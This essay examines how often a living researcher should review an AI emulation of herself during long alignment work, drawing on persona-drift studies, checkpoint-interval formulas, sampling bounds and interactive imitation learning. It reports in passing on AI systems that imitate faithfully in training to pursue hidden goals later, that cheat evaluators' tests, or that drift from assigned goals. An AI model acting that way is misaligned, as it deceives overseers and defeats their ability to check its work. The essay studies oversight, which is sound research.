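# Consulting the living person an AI emulates: how often, what to show, and what it costs

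## What is a checkpoint consultation, and why hold one?

A checkpoint consultation is a planned meeting between a living person (the *original*) and an AI system built to reason as that person would (the *emulation*). The emulation works alone on a long task, and at set points the original reviews the work so far, answers questions about it and makes corrections. They meet because an imitation can be good at the start of a task and poor by the end, and the original is best placed to notice.

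The idea has come up in several forms. Paul Christiano, in *Human in the counterfactual loop*, proposed a system that predicts what its human overseer would say about each decision and asks the overseer only on rare, random occasions. Alexey Turchin's *OpenSideloading* (2025) describes models of living people that run on a very long prompt, which the subject helps to write and then keeps correcting. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) is the closest to the arrangement here. It proposes a language model that emulates a single "principal", asks that person questions and trains on the answers.

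### A researcher and her emulation

Suppose a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has an emulation that works 50 times as fast as she does. She is studying whether a proposed scheme for supervising advanced AI would still work against an AI that was trying to defeat it, and she can meet the emulation for half an hour at a time. The factor of 50 is invented to illustrate the difficulty. An *emulated hour* is the amount of work that would take her one hour. While she works a 40-hour week, the emulation completes 2,000 emulated hours, about a working year. In the half hour a meeting takes, it could complete 25 emulated hours, a little over three of her working days.

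The natural way to build an emulation is *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to predict what a human would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the procedure for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training feeds the network a context from the historical record, and the network assigns a probability to each action the human might have taken. A small change to the weights, called a gradient update, then raises the probability of the action the human really took. For a writer, the context is the text so far and the action is the next word. Written out, training searches for weights *w* that make

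Σ log p_w(a | c)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a context *c* and the human's action *a*. A context that is missing from the record adds nothing to the sum.

One researcher's papers are far too few to train a large model from scratch, so the builder starts with a general language model that has already learned from the writing of a great many people. The builder can then make the model more like the researcher in two ways. One is to put her papers, notes and letters in the *context window*, the text the model can take in at once, which leaves the weights unchanged. The other is *fine-tuning*, further training on her material that changes the weights. Context windows can now hold millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but *Guardian Angels* argues that even this is too small for everything a person has read and written. According to Branwen,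 text in the window mostly helps a model find a solution it learned earlier. If earlier training never covered a kind of problem, more examples in the window may not help at all.

The emulation *drifts* when it departs from what the original would think or do in ways she would not endorse on reflection. Changes she would endorse don't count, because a year of work changes a person's mind too. If the emulation gives up one of her favourite assumptions for a reason she would accept on hearing it, that is progress. But it has drifted if, on the third emulated day, it adopts a definition she would have rejected and builds the next 300 emulated hours of argument on it, which takes six hours of real time.

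### Why copy a particular person

An emulation of a particular person is supposed to add a reason to trust work that nobody can easily check. Speed alone hardly justifies building one, because a general AI research agent is also fast and doesn't need an archive of a person's letters.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge it. In some fields they track a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, those aren't available when they're needed, so people can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, but he also includes part of alignment research, such as formal definitions of agency, accounts of how an AI might become dangerous, and overall arguments that a system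 is safe. The researcher's question about supervision is also conceptual. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of judging such work, which makes it hard to automate, because developers improve an AI by distinguishing its good output from its bad. If they can't, they may end up with an AI that exploits their biases or cheats on their tests, or with output they don't know how to judge.

People can also judge a piece of work by where it came from. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider the professors' reputation and the peer review. People often have good evidence of this sort about human colleagues, for instance that they are honestly trying to get the answer right, but such evidence is harder to get for AI systems. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on the output of Bob, a top alignment researcher, until people trust the AI to act like Bob even on work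 they cannot evaluate. That would be a fast route to automated alignment research at expert level. Carlsmith calls it "a very open question" whether this can be done without access to Bob's thoughts and with only as much text as Bob has produced, though experiments on AI behaviour could address it.

Carlsmith gives Bob only two short paragraphs in a long essay. Carlsmith's main hope is to automate the experimental side of alignment first and use the results to get better at judging the rest. He even allows that conceptual research may be easier to automate, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. He also observes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is any good. An emulation does not help settle that disagreement, because at best it produces what one of those researchers would have produced, with the same blind spots.

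The other reason for copying a person is safety. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. Since an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well, they conclude that it very likely won't do this. They see a serious danger in agents trained by reinforcement, or otherwise built to plan over the long term, whose training aims at competence rather than likeness to people.

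Most of their paper answers objections, two of which are important for emulations. David Krueger suggested that "accomplish X" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue X in ways a human wouldn't. Cohen and Hutter reply that people's actions are easy to distinguish from optimal ones, and that a model which acts like a person in most contexts and like an optimiser in a few would be a complicated way to explain the whole record.

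One argument, adapted from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a goal-seeking part might form inside the network and imitate faithfully during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that nothing in training would lead such a part to model a world that continues after the next update. They also argue that its only useful job in training would be to approve the imitation. A constant could do that just as well, so gradient updates should gradually remove the part. They concede that this second argument is not conclusive, and that networks that reuse the same weights in several places complicate it.

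Their conclusion covers only human extinction, and only systems trained to imitate. A harmless emulation can still do worthless research. Chatbots usually get further training on human ratings after they have learned to predict text, so the assurance probably applies only in part to an emulation that consists of a long prompt given to a chatbot.

### Where the record ends

Both reasons depend on the emulation reasoning as she would, especially on problems where there is the least evidence that it does. Her record covers only problems she has worked on. An emulation that does a year's work in a week will soon reach problems she has never worked on, and its training included no examples of her reasoning about them.

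A builder can test an emulation on old problems by withholding some of the person's past decisions and seeing whether the emulation reproduces them. For new problems, the builder has to extrapolate. Carlsmith describes one way to do this, using physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can grade only the first two. The builder trains the AI on the first level, tests it on the second, and takes the result as evidence about the third. This is sensible, but the emulation may still stop resembling the person on new problems. It would then be producing conceptual research that nobody can check, through a process nobody understands. Because the research would be in the voice of someone readers trust, they would be less wary of it than of the same work from an anonymous model.

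The safety argument probably loses less. It needs the emulation to stay recognisably human only on a matter where nearly all humans agree, and an emulation that copies her badly may still resemble some other person. But the argument assumes that the learner imitates well, which is in doubt outside the record. Lesser failures also matter. The emulation might approve a flawed argument that some AI system is safe, when she would have rejected it. If a developer relied on that argument, they might not get to try again, as Carlsmith points out about errors in safety cases.

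People disagree about how good such copies are now, and an online discussion about emulating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, fairly represents that disagreement. The opening post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, claims that a top language model with a person's writings and a clever prompt "starts thinking like the person". It proposes teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, and a digital Yudkowsky that runs millions of tests against each new model. Turchin suggests a similar use in *OpenSideloading*, which lists securing each model version with a "sideload" (his word for a personal model) among the applications to alignment.

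One commenter replied that a good replica is not easy to make. A language model fine-tuned to talk like somebody would still confabulate, get distracted and fail to learn from experience, so it would be about as ineffective at alignment research as the underlying model. Another commenter, who often asks models to criticise drafts as Yudkowsky would, found that the answers lack his "extreme unique insight". He thought a thousand pages of Yudkowsky's unedited thoughts, which only Yudkowsky could supply, might help. By contrast, a participant who runs a replica of himself on 8 megabytes of text found its answers surprisingly good at times and used it to generate and criticise ideas. He expected a digital Yudkowsky in 2025 to help with routine work, but not to produce insights of genius.

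These are unmeasured impressions of models that newer ones have since overtaken. The complaint about distractibility may well be outdated soon, but the one about likeness could last longer. Branwen, who has published millions of words, thinks GPT-3 seemed to understand him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, although he calls the newer model incomparably more intelligent. He blames the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. This is one man's opinion of his own copies, but it is a reason not to assume that fidelity improves with capability.

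A consultation directly tests the emulation's weak spot, problems that the record doesn't cover. When the researcher gives her view on a problem that is new to both of them, she fills a gap in the record and finds out whether the emulation agreed with her. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, recommends much the same test for any digital twin of a professional. It separates competence, the quality of the work, from personal fidelity, or whose judgment the system represents. The survey recommends measuring fidelity on held-out cases that the person decides from comparable information, and comparing the twin with an ordinary assistant that merely knows the person's preferences.

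The "comparable information" condition is hard to meet when the person has half an hour and the emulation has done a month of work. She also cannot certify that the work is correct, because on a conceptual question she too can only think and argue. Her agreement is primarily evidence that the emulation is faithful to her, and it supports the work's correctness only to the extent that her judgment can be trusted.

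### No trial yet

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a researcher's emulation did extended work while the researcher reviewed it on a schedule. Several projects include parts of this setup. *MirrorMind* (2025) builds emulations of individual scientists from their papers, with one store for facts, another for how the author's thinking changed over time, and a map of the concepts and habits of reasoning the author favours. It tests likeness through question answering rather than months of work on one problem.

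In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed what AI agents had written on the same questions, but the agents were not imitating those researchers. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) follows a single physician-scientist whose agents keep long-term memory and run scheduled jobs. The agents assist, and the physician-scientist makes the scientific judgments.

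*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) is the nearest precedent for measurement. It compares automated researchers' decisions with the human decisions behind 152 papers from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, at three stages: the idea, the design of the experiments and the writing of the paper. It uses a model whose training data ends before those papers appeared, to keep the system from remembering the answers. The same design would work for one person's unpublished decisions, though few people could supply close to 152 projects.

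Branwen may be the first to do this, with himself as the original. *Guardian Angels* outlines a prototype he was exploring in summer 2026, an existing model of under 100 billion parameters fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of his own text. One of his tests is whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish unedited. He reports no results so far.

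## How often should the person be consulted?

The researcher could meet her emulation after a fixed number of emulated hours, at agreed points in the project, or at random. None of these schedules relies on the emulation noticing its own drift, whereas an emulation that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about a mistake it is confident in. How often she should meet it depends mainly on how fast it drifts. Nobody seems to have measured that for a copy of a living researcher, so the best available evidence is about how long chatbots stay in a role.

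### How long do chatbots stay in a role?

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own standing instruction, such as to reply only in French. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer, for example by checking whether it was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction markedly less within eight rounds, and it gradually began following its partner's.

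Li and colleagues hypothesized that the cause was *attention*, the weight a model puts on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In a smaller Llama model, the instruction's share of the attention stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped each time its partner had a turn. If their hypothesis is right, an emulation that writes for hours without hearing from anyone might keep following its instructions for longer than a chatbot does. But a research agent also reads papers and program output, which may well have the same effect as a partner's messages.

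Those models are now very old. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer ones, which played eight fictional characters in conversations of over 100 rounds. In some conversations an interviewer asked the character about itself. In others a user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. An AI judge scored how well each reply fitted the character. Scores were significantly lower by round 7 with ordinary requests and never recovered, while in the interviews the drop became significant only in the final rounds. Larger models also declined, but by less.

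Research is more like the ordinary requests than the interviews, because the emulation has work to do and nobody keeps asking it who it is. The models' failure would also be hard to spot. They went back to answering as they would have with no character, but they stayed coherent, and on some tests their answers improved. An emulation that failed like this would keep producing competent work, and the researcher might not notice that the judgment in it was no longer hers.

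*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting persona drift in recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical scale. In some conversations the model received a correction after turns 8, 16 and 24, and in others only when the ratings had moved past a threshold. The study found no evidence that waiting for a sign of drift worked better than the fixed schedule.

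The wording of the correction made more difference. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character cut the rate of drift by 22–27%, and repeating the whole character description cut it by 35–38%. An instruction about the specific behaviours that had drifted cut it by 87%. That last figure probably overstates the benefit, because the model that wrote the instructions could see ratings on the same scale that the experiment used to measure success. The experiment also defined drift as movement away from the model's own early behaviour, so a model that got the student wrong from the start and stayed wrong would count as stable.

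### Why chat turns don't convert into research hours

"Worse by round 7" can't be used as a schedule for consulting the person, because a round of chat isn't a unit of research. A round may be one quick question, while an emulated hour may involve dozens of steps and no conversation.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to working conditions in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions that people had run with AI agents, mostly for coding, and tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points they copied the conversation so far, asked an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded it so the question couldn't affect the session. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model answered that it had no preferences after meaningless filler text, but chose Python after real coding work. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least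 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner after the real session than after filler of the same length. The change was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards.

The study by Ding and colleagues is weak evidence about emulations because it measured the loss of the ordinary assistant manner, which an emulation is supposed to lose anyway. Also, the models read only about 30,000 characters at a time, far less than the whole session, and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect.

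Other experiments also found that length alone is a poor guide to drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents drifted further from their original goal after spending longer on an intermediate one, but simply adding text between the instruction and the decision had little effect.

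Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in conversations with simulated users. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, and moved furthest from it in therapy and philosophy conversations. The researcher's question about supervision is closer to philosophy than to programming, so results from coding sessions may underestimate drift.

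An emulation that has begun to drift may not correct itself. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to return to the goal. An emulation that works from its own earlier notes may inherit drift in a similar way.

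None of these experiments tested whether a model decides as a particular living person would. *Beyond Recall* (2026) makes the same criticism of PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark, because a system can keep up someone's voice without predicting their decisions. GPT-4.1 and the far weaker LLaMA-3-8b tied on PersonaGym. The research therefore gives reasons to expect drift, possibly early, but doesn't establish how much occurs per emulated hour.

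### A rule for fixed intervals

Choosing how often to consult the person is like choosing how often a long computation should save its state, and similar reasoning works for both. A simulation that takes weeks will probably crash at some point, so the program saves its state at intervals and restarts from the last save. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo after a crash. In 1974 Young derived the interval that loses the least time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler derivation.

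Suppose that drift strikes at an average rate of λ per emulated hour, and that each consultation uses up *c* emulated hours in which the emulation could have worked. If the review interval is τ emulated hours, consultations cost *c*/τ for each hour of work. The chance that drift strikes during an interval is about λτ. It is as likely to strike early as late, so on average it spoils half the interval, τ/2. That makes an expected loss of λτ²/2 per interval, or λτ/2 per hour. The total overhead is about

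c/τ + λτ/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is least where its derivative, −c/τ² + λ/2, equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2c/λ)

At this interval the two costs are equal.

Unlike a crash, which is obvious at once and destroys the work done since the last save, drift goes unnoticed and spoils the work that follows, up to the next consultation. The average loss is half an interval in both cases, so the formula is the same.

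Suppose the researcher's emulation, which works 50 times as fast as she does, stops for each half-hour consultation and drifts once per 100 emulated hours on average. Both the speed and the drift rate are invented. Suppose also that she is free the moment it needs her, since any wait would add to the lost time. The emulation then loses 25 emulated hours to each consultation, λ is 0.01, and the rule gives √(2 × 25 / 0.01), or about 71 emulated hours between consultations.

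The rule is only an approximation, and *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) states that it holds only if the time between failures is long compared with the time a save takes. One hundred hours isn't very long compared with 25, so the best interval is worth calculating directly. In an interval of τ hours, the emulation does on average (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ hours of sound work before it drifts. The interval and the consultation together take τ + c hours. The useful share of the emulation's time is the sound work divided by this total, and it is greatest when the interval is about 63 emulated hours, which pass in 76 minutes.

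Even then, only 53% of the emulation's time produces sound work. Consultations and drifted work take up the rest. The same calculation for other drift rates, still with a cost of 25 emulated hours per consultation, gives:

| Average emulated hours between drifts | Interval by the rule | Interval by direct calculation | Useful share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 16 | 19% |
| 100 | 71 | 63 | 53% |
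| 1,000 | 224 | 216 | 81% |

She doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. With one drift per 100 emulated hours, any interval between 40 and 100 emulated hours keeps the useful share above half. But consulting her only once per 2,000 emulated hours, which is a working week for her, would reduce it to 5%.

The calculation also assumes that she always spots drift and can tell when it began. If she can't tell when it began and has to discard the whole interval, the best interval falls to about 39 emulated hours. If she can tell but misses drift half the time, it falls to about 40, because each miss lets the drift continue for another interval.

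Meeting more often doesn't help, however, if drift takes a long time to show. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that a delay in detecting errors hardly changes the best interval between saves if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. Saxena and colleagues find that when the delay is very long, the best interval is at least as long as the delay. If a bad definition causes no visible trouble for 200 emulated hours, a consultation at hour 63 may reveal nothing wrong.

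Daly later refined the rule to include the time a program needs to recover from a failure, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013). For an emulation, recovery would mean going back to the last sound draft and working in the correction. If that took 10 emulated hours, the 71 would become 74, which hardly matters.

Whether the emulation has to stop during a consultation matters more. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) allows for programs that keep working, more slowly, during a save. If the emulation could do 20 hours of other useful work during a consultation, *c* would fall from 25 to 5 and the rule would give 32 emulated hours. The other work would have to be independent of whatever she was reviewing, or the same drift might affect it.

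The researcher can replace the invented drift rate with her own estimate as she goes. Suppose she holds ten consultations, one every 63 emulated hours, and finds drift in four. The estimated rate is then −ln(0.6)/63, or one drift per 123 emulated hours. Ten consultations are a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different.

### Is the rate of drift constant?

The rule treats drift as equally likely in every emulated hour. There is a related debate about how AI agents fail at long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks and compares their success with the time a person needs for the same task. The longer the task, the less often an agent completes it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant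 chance of decaying. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones that must all succeed, and that the agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive, and he noticed that people didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

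Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, whose parameter *k* determines whether the failure rate falls as the task goes on (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1). The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If drift followed the same pattern, an emulation would become less likely to drift the longer it stayed faithful.

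Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's success curves can't support this conclusion. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent fails at a constant rate within each kind. Nearly all the successes on long tasks will be on easy ones, so the overall curve flattens out as if the agent became more reliable during a task, even though its failure rate on each task stays constant. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

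Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice should be as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the two-hour task is harder than that, the failure rate rises during the task. In an older release of METR's data, all five of the strongest models showed this rising pattern. In a newer release, nine of the ten strongest did, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in either release. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that repeated attempts are independent. Zhao adds that the rising pattern might only mean that long tasks are harder for AI than you would expect from how long they take people.

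Ord's half-life can't supply the value of λ, however well it fits METR's tasks, because it measures task failure rather than drift. If a problem is too hard for the researcher, a faithful emulation should fail at it too. An emulation that has gone back to being an ordinary assistant might solve the problem in a way she would have rejected.

The debate may matter less to her schedule than it seems. If each consultation fully corrects the emulation, every interval starts afresh, so equal intervals are best whether the rate rises or falls within them, and only the best length differs. If consultations don't fully correct the emulation, she should meet it more often as the project goes on if the rate is rising, and less often if the rate is falling. The early changes that Ding and colleagues found are also a reason to hold the first consultation after only a few emulated hours.

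### Reviews before commitments

Some decisions affect far more of the later work than others. A milestone schedule places a consultation just before each of these decisions, instead of at fixed intervals. In the researcher's project, the milestones might be defining successful supervision, choosing which attacks to consider, and deciding to write up a conclusion.

There doesn't seem to be an experiment that compares milestones with fixed intervals for an emulation, but some arithmetic shows when a milestone review is worthwhile. Suppose the emulation is about to adopt a definition and build 300 emulated hours of argument on it, and a half-hour consultation takes 25 emulated hours. If nobody would otherwise look at the work until the end, the consultation saves time on average when the chance that the person would reject the definition is more than about 8% (25/300). If she is going to review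 the work 63 emulated hours later anyway, the consultation can save at most 63 hours, so the chance has to be more than about 40% (25/63).

So if regular consultations reliably catch errors, an extra half hour is worthwhile only for decisions that she is quite likely to reject or that are hard to undo, such as sending a safety argument to a developer who will act on it. But she may need less time if she is consulted before the emulation commits to a definition, because she can then look at a short list of options instead of having to find the definition inside 63 hours of polished argument. If five minutes are enough, the consultation takes up about 4 emulated hours, and a 7% chance of rejection justifies it even with regular consultations.

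Milestones are hard to recognise when they arrive. If the emulation decides what counts as one, the schedule still depends on its judgment, and it might introduce a crucial definition in passing without flagging it. The researcher can list the milestones before work starts and tie some of them to events that a simple program can detect, such as a change to the file of definitions. She won't foresee all of them, because research rarely follows its plan exactly. Some projects also go a long time without a milestone. A fixed maximum interval between consultations protects against both problems.

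### Random consultations

Christiano's proposal uses consultations mainly to train and test a predictor of human judgment. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a copy of his post, each time the system needs a human's feedback, there is a small random chance (0.001% in his example) that it asks the human and gives them the relevant context. Whether or not it asks, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say. The human's real answer can come long after the decision.

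The person's answers therefore give the system real judgments to predict and let anyone check its predictions, but they don't steer individual decisions. The system must not be able to tell in advance how the coin will land, or it could predict her carefully only on the questions that reach her. Christiano would not reduce the probability to zero, because the system needs some examples of her judgment and she needs to stay in practice.

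The arrangement suits an emulation, which already predicts what one person would say. The emulation never has to wait, and the researcher can think about a question for as long as she likes. But a probability of 0.001% makes sense only for a system that makes a huge number of decisions. Suppose, again for illustration, that her emulation makes 20 decisions per emulated hour, or 40,000 in her working week. At 0.001%, she would see one question every two and a half weeks. To see 60 a week, she would have to raise the probability to 0.15%.

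Sixty answers can tell her quite a lot. Suppose that she checks 60 randomly drawn decisions and finds none that she would reject. If the emulation were getting a fraction *p* of its decisions wrong, the chance of 60 clean results would be

(1 − p)^60

If *p* = 5%, the chance of 60 clean results is 4.6%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 is wrong, the limit rises to about 8%. She would need 299 clean results to lower the limit to 1%, and nearly 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

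Milestone reviews can't give her this kind of estimate, because milestones aren't typical decisions. Random review can, but only for the period she sampled, since the emulation may drift afterward. The sample also measures agreement with her, so any mistake she would have made herself counts as correct.

Random review usually misses rare, serious errors. An error rate of 5% still allows 2,000 wrong decisions among 40,000. Suppose the emulation gets only ten of the 40,000 wrong, but each error would ruin the project. A random sample of 60 decisions would include at least one of the ten about 1.5% of the time. If the only serious error is one bad definition, the sample would include it about 0.15% of the time, although 300 emulated hours of work may depend on it.

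The bound counts every decision equally, whatever its consequences. The researcher could sample important decisions more often, but someone has to identify them first, as with milestones. A sensible compromise is to review every commitment on her list and sample from the rest, though a grave error that looked like a routine choice would probably still be missed.

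## Can the emulation decide when to ask?

If the emulation could tell when it was likely to decide differently from the researcher, it could ask her about those decisions and make the rest itself. She might then see some of the serious errors that random review misses, without reading hundreds of decisions the emulation would get right anyway. Engineers have built robots and game-playing programs that ask for help in this way for well over a decade. These programs can learn a lot from a few questions, but they don't ask about mistakes they have no sign of.

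### How errors compound

A program that learns from a person's record sees only the situations that person got into. Its own mistakes lead it into other situations, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε per step in the situations the person would have reached, and a bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps, its mistakes can cost as much as

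T²ε

T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and may ruin all the steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the upper limit T²ε is 10. If no mistake is repaired, the average number of bad steps is about 4.9 in 100. If each mistake ruined only its own step, the average would be Tε, or 0.1. For the same reason, the loss per interval in the rule for fixed consultations, λτ²/2, grows with the square of the interval.

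At the 20 decisions per emulated hour assumed earlier, the researcher's emulation makes 100 decisions in six minutes of her time. After an hour of her time, it has made 1,000 decisions, and the limit has risen to 1,000 and no longer rules anything out.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the program trains on the demonstrations.
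2. The program attempts the task itself, and the person says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier examples and trains again on the whole collection.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the builder keeps the version that does best in a test.

With DAgger, the cost is at most about

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and *u* is the largest loss one wrong step can cause if the person takes over immediately. If the person can always recover with a loss of about one step, *u* is 1 and the limit for 100 steps is 0.1. If some mistakes can't be undone, *u* can be as large as T, and the limit goes back up to 10.

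Most research decisions probably have a small *u*, because the researcher can replace a bad definition as soon as she sees it. Sending a flawed safety argument to a developer has a large *u*. But *u* doesn't include the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. The guarantee accounts for that harm only by assuming that the program has learned to behave well in the situations its mistakes lead to.

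DAgger gives the researcher a reason to review the emulation's work instead of just handing over more of her notes. More notes would only add examples from situations she gets into herself, so she has to look at the emulation's work to provide examples for the situations it gets into.

But she couldn't use DAgger as it stands. It requires an answer for every step, and its guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *u*T, even with unlimited data in each round. Ignoring constants, 100 rounds of a single 100-step run would take 10,000 answers, or four weeks of full-time work at a minute each. In one of their tests, on the video game Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues could ask as many questions as they liked because the expert was a planning program.

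### Is plain imitation really that bad?

The gap between T²ε and Tε was long a standard argument for asking. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap came from the way earlier work had analysed plain imitation. The paper studied programs that learn by maximising the log probability of the expert's actions. This is the sum given at the start, and language models learn to predict text the same way. The main result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that some setting of the program's weights reproduces the expert exactly, and that the program uses the same weights at every step. Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations the program needs grows only in proportion to T, and in general no method of asking the expert can improve on that.

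The proof uses the chance of error over a whole run instead of adding up a chance for each step. Until the imitator first does something the expert wouldn't do, both have faced identical situations. So the chance that they ever act differently is the same whichever is in charge, and it no longer matters that the imitator trained only on the expert's runs. With *n* demonstrations, this chance is at most proportional to 1/*n*, however long the runs are. The average loss is at most this chance multiplied by the value of a whole run.

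Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer runs didn't make the imitators worse. Their text-generation tests gave broadly the same result, though less clearly.

An emulation of a living researcher meets few of these conditions. She might answer the same question differently on two days. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of T, and that asking doesn't remove this difficulty in the worst case. Also, probably no setting of the weights reproduces her exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies this situation by comparing the trained model with the best model available. It finds that ordinary next-word training can fall further behind the best model as the text gets longer. With a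 more robust version of the training, the gap grows at most roughly in proportion to length, but no training of this kind can do better. Compounding error is therefore still a risk for the emulation, but not inevitable.

Foster and colleagues also measure the expert's effort in complete demonstrations. For a researcher, one demonstration might be a whole project with every decision written down, whereas answering a single question takes minutes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures effort in single answers instead, and by that measure asking does beat plain imitation, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from. Its algorithm lets the program run, picks one situation at random from the run, asks the expert about it and trains on the answer. This is close to the random consultation described earlier, which suggests that an emulation could gain from answers even if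 it couldn't tell when to ask.

### When to interrupt

Several methods let the program decide when it needs the person. SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2017) trains a second network to predict whether the program's action will differ from the person's by more than a set threshold. When it predicts this, the person takes over. EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues, 2019) uses several imitators and calls the person when they disagree enough.

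Both ideas could work for an emulation. A separate model could estimate the chance that the researcher would reject each decision. Or the builder could make several emulations of her, perhaps from different parts of her archive, and ask her whenever they disagreed. *Guardian Angels* proposes an ensemble of fine-tuned models for this purpose, as a way to estimate uncertainty about every action using fairly little compute.

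A program with a single threshold can call the person, take back control a moment later, and soon call again. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two thresholds instead. The robot calls for help when the predicted difference rises above the higher threshold. While the person is in control, the robot measures the actual difference by comparing the action it would have taken with what the person did, and it takes back control only when that difference falls below the lower threshold.

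Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

B = L × C + D

where *C* is the number of times control changes hands, *L* is the time each change takes, and *D* is the number of actions the person performs, each taking one unit of time. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because every intervention involves two changes. Two interventions of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20.

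They tested both rules on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with ten attempts for each method. The robot did not learn from the help it received during these attempts.

| Method | Successful attempts | Changes of control | Human actions | Failures because the robot didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 of 10 | none | none | not applicable |
| One threshold (SafeDAgger) | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 | 3 |
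| Two thresholds (LazyDAgger) | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 | 2 |

The second threshold cut the interruptions by more than half, but the person performed about a quarter more actions. That trade is worthwhile unless switching takes almost no time. If each switch into or out of the emulation's work took the researcher five times as long as answering one question, the burden at these counts would be 148 units with two thresholds and 299 with one.

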